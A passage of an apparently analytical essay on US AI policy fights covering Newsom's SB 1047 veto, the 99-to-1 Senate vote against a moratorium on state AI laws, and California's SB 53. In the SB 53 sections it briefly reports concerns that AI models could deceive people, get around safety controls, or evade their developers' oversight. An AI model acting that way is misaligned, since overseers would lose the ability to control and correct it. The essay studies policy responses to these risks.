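The letters seem to have influenced the veto message. Lofgren told Wiener that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". In his message, Newsom used the same eight words to describe the work of the federal AI Safety Institute. Lofgren called the science of AI safety "still in its infancy", and Newsom said the same of the technology. An eight-word match is unlikely to be a coincidence, but Newsom or his staff may have picked up the wording secondhand, since phrases like these circulate among officials and lobbyists.

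Newsom adopted the letters' complaint about evidence and, in milder form, their concern for innovation, but left out their argument about open-source models. Lofgren and Eshoo also wanted the state to defer to Congress, whereas Newsom explicitly disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. Federalism therefore does not explain the veto, whatever part it played for the letter writers. Even they did not always favor federal control, and noted that they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption.

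### How one claim reached several letters

The bill's shutdown requirement did not cover copies of a model that other people had downloaded, although Fei-Fei Li had argued in *Fortune* that this "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community". Her general concern about open source was better founded. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer who had tested a model properly might still be liable if someone else modified it and caused harm.

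In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Garrison Lovely traced how the claim spread from there. Nancy Pelosi cited both Li and the House members when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members in its own letter. Lovely supported the bill and considered much of the campaign against it dishonest. He also noted that Li had not told *Fortune*'s readers that Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm leading that campaign, had invested in her company. The industry group NetChoice also cited the House letter in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). A governor who counted these opponents separately would have overestimated how many had reached their view independently.

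Pelosi's statement mattered because she was a former House speaker from San Francisco. According to KQED, she wrote that many members of Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Politico reported a less flattering motive, that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's House seat. Pelosi said that people who believed this did not know what they were talking about and that her position had "nothing to do with elections". No public evidence settles whether this was her motive.

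### Lobbyists and donors

OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Trade groups for Google and Meta also lobbied against it, MPR News (2024) reported. The companies' arguments were mostly about growth. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Meta told lawmakers that the bill would deter innovation, as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that it would weaken America's global lead in technology.

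How much they spent on SB 1047 is unknown. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, but that total includes lobbying on dozens of other policies and excludes the busiest weeks of the campaign, which came later.

Newsom also has personal and financial ties to the technology industry. Google's founders were guests at his wedding, and Salesforce's chief executive is godfather to his oldest child. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his defense in the 2021 recall election. One was Ron Conway, an early investor in many Silicon Valley companies.

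The rest of the case depends on supporters of the bill. Astral Codex Ten, citing anonymous sources among them, says that Conway gave $200,000, helped to organize the industry against the recall and "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047. Transformer's opinion article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* says that Conway, an investor in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, "reportedly" lobbied hard, and that Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist. The article concludes that Newsom, who has presidential ambitions, could not risk alienating such people. The donation and the hiring are evidence of access to Newsom, but it is an inference that they decided the veto, and nobody has published a record of what Conway or Kinney said to him.

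Newsom's decisions on other technology bills give some evidence about why he vetoed SB 1047. In 2024 he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for minors, over the objections of a trade group whose members include Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple. In 2022 he signed a children's privacy law that NetChoice then sued to block. So technology companies did not always get their way with him, at least where children were involved. But in both 2023 and 2024 he vetoed versions of a self-driving truck bill backed by the Teamsters union, whose concerns about jobs and road safety did not depend on superhuman AI. A governor who wanted to protect a growing local industry would have made all these decisions, and so might one who was attentive to donors but unwilling to oppose parents.

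### The polls

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates oversight of AI, polled Californians in July. Its question mentioned supporters' fears of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' worries about small and open-source developers. Opponents ran their own poll from August 9 to 12, which The American Prospect attributed to the Chamber of Commerce. Their poll described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI, and "small startup companies" that might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". Few small start-ups could have afforded to train a model large enough for SB 1047 to cover.

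The American Prospect also reported that the Chamber got its numbers into Politico's California newsletter before publishing the full results. AIPI then worked out a new question with Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who was skeptical of regulating AI.

| Poll of Californians, 2024 | Who chose the wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), July | Advocates of oversight | 59% | 20% |
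| *August 2024 Statewide Survey Polling Memo SB 1047* (2024) | Opponents of the bill | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* | AIPI and Ball together | 62% | 25% |

Support varied by 34 points with the wording, which suggests that most respondents had no firm opinion beforehand. The joint poll is the best guide, and it found a clear majority in favor. Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, published higher figures of 77 percent in California and 80 percent nationally in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). Newsom was therefore not following public opinion, but he may have guessed that the people who had been calling him would remember the bill at the next election and that few other voters would.

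### Did the focus on catastrophe cost the bill support?

Some Democrats who complained that the risks were hypothetical may have thought that a bill about engineered pandemics and runaway models addressed the wrong problem. They might have backed similar duties if Wiener had justified them by present harms. Or they may have wanted to protect the industry and used the complaint as a respectable reason to oppose the bill.

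Lofgren's skepticism seems to have been more than an excuse. She and Eshoo pointed to a Science Committee hearing in October 2023, four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, where the linguist Emily Bender had contradicted many of the assumptions they saw in the bill. Some supporters also regretted the bill's emphasis. Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office under President Biden, told CalMatters that she liked the testing requirement but was disappointed that the bill lacked protections for civil rights and workers.

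The focus on catastrophe did not visibly reduce support for the bill among Democratic voters, however, so any Democrats it put off were mainly those in office. In AIPI's July poll, Democrats who had just heard about biological weapons and cyberattacks supported the bill by 71 percent to 10, a much wider margin than among independents or Republicans.

A focus on present harms also seems unlikely to have appeased the industry. NetChoice told Newsom that the harms in SB 1047 were "entirely theoretical", yet it also opposed the limits on addictive feeds, which concerned products that children were already using. ABC News reported that two broad California bills, one on labeling AI-generated content and one on discrimination by AI in employment, died in August 2024 after growing opposition from technology companies. Lofgren had named discrimination among the demonstrable risks that deserved attention.

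Newsom's own motive was more likely competitiveness than doubts about the evidence. He volunteered the concern about competitiveness in May and again in September, before he had to justify a decision, and it fits his vetoes of the truck bills. The complaint about evidence then allowed him to reject SB 1047 while agreeing that the danger was real. But he raised both concerns in the same appearance at Dreamforce, and he may have thought that a speculative benefit did not justify what he saw as a definite economic cost. If so, he held both objections sincerely.

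Drafts of the veto message or the governor's call logs could help show whether Newsom was worried mainly about cost or thought catastrophe too hypothetical to legislate about, especially if they showed that his staff had objected to the size threshold in the spring. His response to a cheaper bill with the same purpose is a better test, because he should have vetoed that too if he thought the risk too hypothetical. He signed such a bill, SB 53, a year later, which suggests that he was mainly worried about cost, although by then he also had the experts' report he had requested, which may have changed his view of the risk.

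## The 99 to 1 Senate vote against a moratorium on state AI laws

In the year between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signature on SB 53, Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws. The House passed a ten-year moratorium in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

By the time of the vote, predictions of AGI were far more common than during the fight over SB 1047, and Dario Amodei had cited his two-year forecast in arguing against the moratorium. If such predictions could influence votes in Congress, this was a good opportunity.

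### Why four Republicans were enough

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass a bill on taxes and spending with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans held 53 seats, so they could pass Trump's bill without any Democratic votes. But the bill had to follow the Byrd Rule, which bars provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on which provisions are allowed.

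A plain ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends federal money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the House's ban as a condition on federal grants, as The Texas Tribune (2025) explained.

Reconciliation made the moratorium possible but also easy to remove. Senators can offer amendments during a long final voting session, and an amendment to strike a provision needs only a simple majority. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus opposed the moratorium, four Republicans could join them to remove it, 51 to 49. With only three, the vote would tie at 50, and the amendment would fail unless the vice president voted for it.

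In late June, The Texas Tribune counted four Republicans among the moratorium's firmest opponents: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Rand Paul of Kentucky. Judging by public positions, the opponents had exactly the votes they needed and could not lose any of the four unless a fifth Republican joined them. Susan Collins of Maine eventually joined them. *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium, lists her as a sponsor of the amendment to strike it.

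Republican leaders also had few votes to spare on the budget bill as a whole. The Senate passed it 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and the House approved the Senate's version 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. If the moratorium had stayed in the bill and two of the 218 had voted no because of it, the House would have tied 216 to 216 and the bill would have failed.

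### From two pages in the House to $42 billion in broadband money

The House passed its version of the moratorium on May 22, 2025. It directly prohibited states from enforcing rules on AI and automated decisions for ten years, with narrow exceptions, according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards.

Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known about the ban, on pages 278 and 279 of the bill, when she voted. IAPP reported that Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who had proposed it, conceded, "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've." The House vote is therefore poor evidence of what members thought about AI.

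Cruz's first version put a state's share of a $42 billion broadband program at risk if the state regulated AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he revised it in late June so that the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The parliamentarian ruled that the revised version complied with the Byrd Rule.

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, argued that the larger sum was still in danger. She had grounds for this, because the last version of the provision did not clearly limit the penalty to the new money. As printed in the Congressional Record (2025), it let the Commerce Department take back "grant funds" from a state that accepted any of the new money and then broke the pause. Cruz had added the grants to satisfy a budget rule, but they gave senators from rural states a reason to worry about a provision on AI. Axios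 judged that the tactic had backfired.

Republicans outside Washington also turned against the moratorium. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led 17 Republican governors in a letter to congressional leaders. The governors wrote that they supported Trump's vision of American dominance in AI, but not a provision "that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens" (quoted in Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). Forty state attorneys general objected too, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee.

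Many of these officials had existing laws to defend. Texas had just enacted a broad AI law, and its legislature would not meet in regular session again for two years. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, told Woolf that her first thought was that Congress would undo protections for children and leave Texas unable to respond.

### The Blackburn-Cruz deal

Blackburn opposed the moratorium while also looking for a compromise. On June 18 she joined Cantwell and the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee for an online discussion of the moratorium's dangers. A week later she sent Senate Majority Leader John Thune a letter opposing it, which Hawley also signed. Axios (2025) reported that she privately offered Cruz a shorter pause that same week, with exemptions for certain state laws.

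On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal. The pause would last five years instead of ten, and states could keep enforcing laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's rights over their name, image, voice and likeness. Tennessee had passed such a law in 2024, the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. According to Politico, as cited by Transformer, Blackburn also thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

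At 9:55 that evening, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published an analysis of the new text, *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025). They concluded that the text would probably not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

The exception covered "generally applicable" laws, including child safety and likeness laws, but only if they addressed AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". A general law against fraud would probably qualify, because it applies to an AI company and a car dealer alike. But the ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. By this logic, the more specifically a state had written a law to deal with AI, the less likely the exception was to protect it.

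Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that the condition applied only to the last item on the list, the judge-made rules known as common law, partly because a comma separated the condition from the whole list, and partly because common law is general and rarely singles out a technology. They added that companies could probably sue to block enforcement, so even a state with the better argument might spend years in court.

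Supporters of the deal read the passage more generously. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, published by the R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer had first proposed a moratorium, argued that the compromise simply named a few kinds of law that the exemption for general laws already covered. No court ever had to decide which reading was correct, but the text could not give a senator certainty that Tennessee's musicians would be protected.

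The objection spread quickly on Monday. More than 130 organizations wrote that many child safety laws "burden AI systems by design", because legislators passed them to address problems that algorithms created (Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*). The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, considered the compromise worse than the original in one respect, because it extended the burden test to long-standing common law. Cantwell warned that the compromise could hurt thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies, because plaintiffs would have to show that the law they relied on passed the test (Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*).

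### Why Blackburn withdrew

Blackburn abandoned the deal late on Monday, about a day after announcing it. She thanked Cruz for his efforts but said "the current language is not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She said Congress should not block states from protecting their citizens before it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law.

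IAPP traced her reversal to the letter from the 130 organizations and reported that she walked away when Cruz would not remove the words about burden. This matches her own explanation, on the Senate floor and afterwards, that the problem was the language.

Others emphasize pressure from the populist right. Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump adviser, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, reportedly called her office. Davis had gone on Bannon's show to urge viewers to phone their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". He said he had also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Cruz told the Senate that Trump had described the compromise to him by phone as "a terrific agreement", but Trump did not campaign for it in public.

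These explanations are compatible. The legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to think she had made a bad bargain, and the calls made it harder to stick to it. The text probably mattered more. She already knew that Bannon's audience disliked the idea of a pause when she accepted one on Sunday, but her information about which laws would survive had changed by Monday night. IAPP thought her withdrawal made the Kids Online Safety Act much less likely to advance, because it had angered the committee leaders who controlled the bill.

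Blackburn was a pivotal legislator who changed position within a day and said why, which is rare and the strongest kind of evidence. She changed her mind because of an argument about the scope of an exception for children and musicians.

### How 52 Republicans came to vote yes

Without Blackburn's support, Cruz withdrew their compromise, telling the Senate that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted, because many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Blackburn asked for a roll call. Sometime after 4 a.m., 99 senators, including Cruz, voted for her amendment.

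The 99 senators who voted to remove the moratorium included its main sponsor, who had fought for it for weeks and defended it on the floor minutes earlier. Todd Young of Indiana also voted to remove it, though he had seen a moratorium as a way to force Congress to write its own rules and apparently favored one lasting until the end of Trump's term. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the budget bill as a whole, cast the only no vote.

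The 99 to 1 margin was unusual for that night. In the Congressional Record, the votes immediately before and after it, on Medicare and on tax credits for wind and solar power, both failed 47 to 53 with no Republican in favor. Once the moratorium was certain to lose, voting for it would have offended governors and parents at home and achieved nothing, so the 52 Republican votes against it are weak evidence that those senators wanted states to regulate AI.

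Senators were much more closely divided than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Before the deal, the split was about 51 to 49 against the moratorium, counting Democrats and the four Republicans who openly opposed it. Some other Republicans, such as John Cornyn of Texas, were concerned but uncommitted. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbied against the moratorium, told Woolf that everyone "sort of realised that the votes weren't there". Cruz insisted that the votes had been there the day before. Both could be right, because a few senators could change the result.

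### The reasons Republicans gave

The table sorts the reasons of Republicans who opposed the moratorium, including some who had no vote in Congress but pressured those who did.

| Reason | Who gave it | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Federalism | Blackburn, Greene, the 17 governors | States should keep the power to protect their citizens |
| Child safety | Blackburn, Paxton | State laws already protect children from AI, and Congress has passed too little |
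| Distrust of large technology companies | Blackburn, Bannon, Davis | The companies would exploit people or escape the law |
| Jobs | Blackburn, indirectly | AI copies of musicians' voices threaten their work |
| AI's future power | Greene | Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years |

Blackburn gave the fullest account a week after the vote, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children* (2025). She listed copyright infringement, copied voices and AI-generated sexual images, including images of children. She added that states can respond quickly to new problems and that Congress can later choose the best of their solutions. She did not mention AGI, extinction or any forecast of what AI would become. Tennessee attorney general Jonathan Skrmetti came a little closer when he praised her in a statement that her office published in *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium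 from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), but the power he described was that of the companies, which he called perhaps "the most powerful corporations in human history".

Much less is on record about the other four senators. Hawley promised on Bannon's podcast to get the moratorium out of the bill, and a lobbyist recalled him wanting to burn the proposal "to the ground". His reasons are easy to guess from the 2023 hearings, where he worried about workers, children and the power of two or three companies, and wanted injured people to be able to sue. The moratorium would have restricted state laws on civil liability for AI. Paul told The Texas Tribune that he would support an amendment, but the newspaper gave no reason for him or for Johnson, and EPIC thanked Collins without giving hers. Paul often opposes federal power, so federalism is a natural guess. Nothing in these accounts suggests that any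 of the four worried about AGI, though they may have done so privately.

Concerns about jobs came mainly from the left. The International Longshore and Warehouse Union, for example, objected that the moratorium would leave states unable to protect workers from automation in ports, warehouses and hospitals.

Greene was the only pivotal Republican who made an argument about future AI. In a post quoted in full by the Washington Examiner (2025), she called the ban a violation of states' rights and wrote of having "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years. She promised to vote against the budget bill if it came back with the ban in it. She also wrote that "We should be reducing federal power and preserving state power", especially when even experts could not tell what AI might do.

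In Greene's post, this argument that AI is unpredictable supports her argument about states' rights. A confident forecast would have supported it less well, because someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2027 could just as easily conclude that the country needed one strong federal law. Greene changed her position after learning that the clause existed, and there is no sign that a new argument about AI caused the change.

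The bill passed by one vote in May, so her vote was enough to decide the outcome. By July she would have needed one of the bill's other supporters to join her to defeat it. Her threat to vote against it was believable, since *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* (Andrews) lists her among several House members who would not accept the ban. But the Senate removed the ban before she had to carry out the threat.

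Like Greene, who wanted states to be able to regulate AI, Cornyn thought the technology was moving too fast to foresee. But this made him reluctant to impose federal rules, because he doubted that Congress could "keep up with the evolving technology".

### China and the patchwork

Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and let China overtake them. Cruz's side of the committee promised in a release (Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*) that the provision would help the United States "beat China in the AI race", and quoted start-up, retail and manufacturing groups that feared a patchwork of laws. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that companies needed to develop technology for the military without interference from "anti-innovation politicians". David Sacks, Trump's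 AI adviser, compared regulating AI now to "killing this thing in the cradle", Gizmodo reported.

Sam Altman had told Cruz in May that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). In January he had predicted that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. Amodei expected powerful AI about as soon or sooner, but he opposed the moratorium, so a senator could not have decided how to vote from the two men's forecasts alone.

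The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strike AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and congressional leaders and White House advisers supported it. Industry money and party alignment therefore both favored passage, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In several earlier fights, these two factors had favored the eventual outcome or at least not hindered it.

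The race argument failed here because opponents accepted its premise. The Republican governors endorsed American dominance in AI in the same letter that rejected the moratorium. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told the Associated Press that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". Thierer, who had originally proposed the idea of a moratorium, thought hostility to large technology companies was "the differentiating factor". A September retrospective, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025), instead described the dispute as one over whether states or Washington should write the rules. Thierer's explanation best fits Bannon and Davis, while the retrospective's best fits the governors. Child safety and musicians' rights seem to have mattered more to Blackburn than either issue, since she was willing to suspend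 most other state laws on AI for five years.

### Would a ban on extreme-risk laws have passed?

Three days after the vote, Shakeel Hashim, who writes about AI policy for Transformer, called it a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. He bet that a moratorium only on laws like SB 1047, which targeted extreme risks, would have passed.

The deal Blackburn accepted on Sunday supports him. It would have stopped participating states from enforcing requirements on the design, performance or documentation of AI models unless those requirements came from federal or general law. This would have covered safety protocols and audits like those in SB 1047, and Blackburn asked for no exception for them. Someone who believed that AGI was two to five years away would have expected a five-year pause to cover the most dangerous period. Blackburn accepted this part of the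 deal and left over a different part.

A narrower moratorium would also have threatened fewer people's interests. Republican governors and attorneys general would have had no frontier AI laws of their own to defend, since even California and New York had not yet enacted one. Parents such as Megan Garcia, who wrote to lawmakers after her 14-year-old son's suicide and blames a chatbot for it, would have had less reason to oppose it. Musicians, critics of carmakers and groups fighting robocalls would also have had little at stake.

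The vote count makes the bet less safe. If Blackburn had supported a narrow ban while the Democrats, Hawley, Paul and Johnson all opposed it, there would have been 50 votes to remove it, one short of a majority. Collins could have cast the 51st. Anyone who opposed the moratorium on states' rights grounds would have objected to a narrow one too. But eight House Democrats from California had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, so some Senate Democrats might have supported a narrow ban. Hashim may well be right, but these senators' public positions suggest the vote would have been close.

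Others give AI safety groups more credit for the result, and Hashim partly agrees. He wrote that Blackburn might not have changed her mind without the work of Encode (the youth movement, formerly called Encode Justice, that had sponsored SB 1047), Americans for Responsible Innovation, LawAI and others. The timing supports this claim. LawAI published its analysis about 30 hours before the roll call, and advocacy groups brought it to Senate leaders the next day.

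But other people might have found the flaw. Cantwell's staff, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media attacked the deal before the vote, and any lawyer who worked on AI laws would probably have noticed the clause about "disproportionate burden". Much of the coalition also had no particular connection to AI safety. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America told The Markup (2025) that pressure from a wide range of groups was key, and the opponents included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. The safety groups probably made the coalition faster and better informed, which could have been decisive in a fight this close, but they did not create most of the opposition.

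These groups mostly lobbied with other people's arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation talked about states' rights, consumer protection and the "new concerns" about jobs or online safety that might appear over ten years. LawAI's analysis was about a comma and a legal test. The Alliance for Secure AI was more direct, preparing advertisements for Fox News streaming and Newsmax that highlighted past warnings from conservatives, including Cruz, about AI reaching superhuman capabilities and "going rogue". The warnings included no date, and Cruz continued to defend the moratorium.

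Worry about superhuman AI may have had a less visible influence through Bannon. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind, "a de facto God", was among the most blasphemous things a person could do. Bannon wrote the foreword to Allen's book on the subject. But on the night of the vote, Bannon told the *Wall Street Journal* that "tech bros" could not go without regulation for a decade. That complaint is about the companies and would apply equally to social media.

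The argument that AGI is near therefore probably affected this vote only indirectly, if at all. Fear of advanced AI is a large part of why some of these groups exist and had lawyers ready on a Sunday night. That fear helped put them in a position to influence Blackburn, but they talked to her about Tennessee's musicians and children.

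## California's SB 53: the same governor signs a frontier AI law

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and both covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Two of the three sponsors were also the same, while Secure AI Project replaced another safety group, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as the third. These similarities allow an unusually close comparison for AI politics, but several things besides the text had changed in the meantime.

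### What was different in 2025

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Test for critical harms, and hold a model back if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown and audits | Ability to stop every copy under the developer's control; yearly outside audits | Neither |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
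| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training; 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation |
| Companies | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed; Anthropic thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Anthropic in support; trade groups opposed or wanted changes |
| Expert report | None | Published in June 2025 |
| Federal policy | Biden's reporting order in force | Order gone; Senate had removed the moratorium on state laws |
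| AI progress, according to Assembly staff | GPT-4 unlikely to cause a critical harm | Newest models ahead of human experts on some tests |

Most of the details about SB 53 come from the September 11 staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publicly describe how they test for and address catastrophic risks and how they protect their models from theft, and they must publish a report with each new model. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties.

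The state does not decide what a good framework looks like. A company could comply by publishing a weak test for whether its model helps people make biological weapons and then running it, but could be fined if it promised a strict test and skipped it. The largest fine under SB 1047 would have been $10 million for a first offense involving a training run that used $100 million of computing. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company with the full duties.

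Both bills protect whistleblowers and set up a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Both also address loss of control. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

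Developers must also assess models that they use only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. This clause matches worries about AGI more closely than anything in SB 1047. In *AI 2027*, the danger grows inside a company that uses AI to do its research, and the AI Futures Project, which published that scenario, registered support for SB 53. But staff traced the clause to the governor's expert group, so it is not clear that it was included because of forecasts about AGI.

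### The expert group's report

Newsom had announced the group along with his veto. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had written against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and, after public comment, the final version on June 17, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

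In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued mainly from evidence and history. They saw growing evidence for "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". They advised legislators to focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. To argue for disclosure, they cited the tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

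Some of their reasoning was about future systems, which they warned may learn to deceive people and get around safety controls "when sufficiently capable". But they gave no date for this, and none of the passages that legislative staff took from the report is a forecast of AGI. On the day Newsom signed the bill, the three leaders wrote in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) of AI continuing "its long journey of development". They probably would not have chosen that phrase if they had expected AGI within two years.

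### What the bill lost between July and September

Until July, SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener added the safety frameworks and incident reports on July 8, three weeks after the experts' report came out and one week after the US Senate removed the moratorium. On July 16, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter, most importantly by requiring yearly outside audits from 2030. Committee staff explained that the date was set late to give an auditing industry time to grow.

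By September 5, amendments had undone much of this:

- The audits were gone.
- The revenue threshold for the full duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million.
- The attorney general could no longer update the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department would recommend changes to the legislature instead.
- Contractors had lost their whistleblower protection.
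- Developers would send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state in confidence, rather than publish the assessments.
- Cities and counties could not pass their own rules for frontier models.

One change instead broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained at the September 11 hearing that the committee was hearing the bill again because it had changed so much, according to CalMatters' transcript.

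Staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes moved it further from the expert report in at least two ways. Legislators dropped audits that would have provided some of the independent evaluation the experts had stressed. They also set a threshold based on a developer's size, which the experts had cautioned against because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups quoted that warning in their letter against the bill. Both changes reduced what the law would cost companies, so the expert report cannot fully explain the final text.

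### The votes

| Floor vote | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, in May | 32–1. Probably all 32 Democrats yes | 37–0. Yes: 27 Democrats, 10 Republicans |
| Assembly | 48–16. Yes: 46 Democrats, 2 Republicans. No: 7 Democrats, 9 Republicans | 59–7. Yes: 55 Democrats, 4 Republicans. No: 7 Republicans |
| Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's amendments | 30–9. Probably 30 Democrats yes, 9 Republicans no | 29–8. Probably 29 Democrats yes, 8 Republicans no |

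The vote totals for SB 53 come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025) lists the Assembly's vote by name, and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) does the same for the May vote. The party split in the final Senate vote is an inference. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) lists at least five other bills that passed 29 to 8 at the end of the session, including bills on public campaign financing and on changes of name and gender. The same eight Republicans probably voted against all of them.

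The unanimous Senate vote in May is poor evidence of support for frontier AI rules, because the bill did not yet require safety frameworks. After the Assembly added that requirement, most Senate Republicans apparently turned against the bill. Assembly Republicans were less hostile. Only seven of the 20 voted against SB 53, though all of them voted against Wiener's transit funding bill the same day.

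Assembly Democrats were much more united on SB 53 than they had been on SB 1047 in 2024. Fifty-five of 60 (92 percent) voted for it, compared with 46 of 62 (74 percent) for the earlier bill. Not all of them needed to be persuaded of SB 53's merits, though. Senate staff recorded an early count of 45 to 7, so 14 of the yes votes probably came in after the bill had already passed.

Jacqui Irwin, who had asked Wiener in 2024 what the harm would be in waiting, voted against SB 1047 but for SB 53. A year of AI progress might have convinced her that waiting was harmful, but SB 53 was also far less demanding than SB 1047, and the roll call does not show which of these mattered to her.

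The legislature passed both bills by comfortable majorities, so Newsom's decision determined the outcome each time.

### Less about extinction, more about AGI

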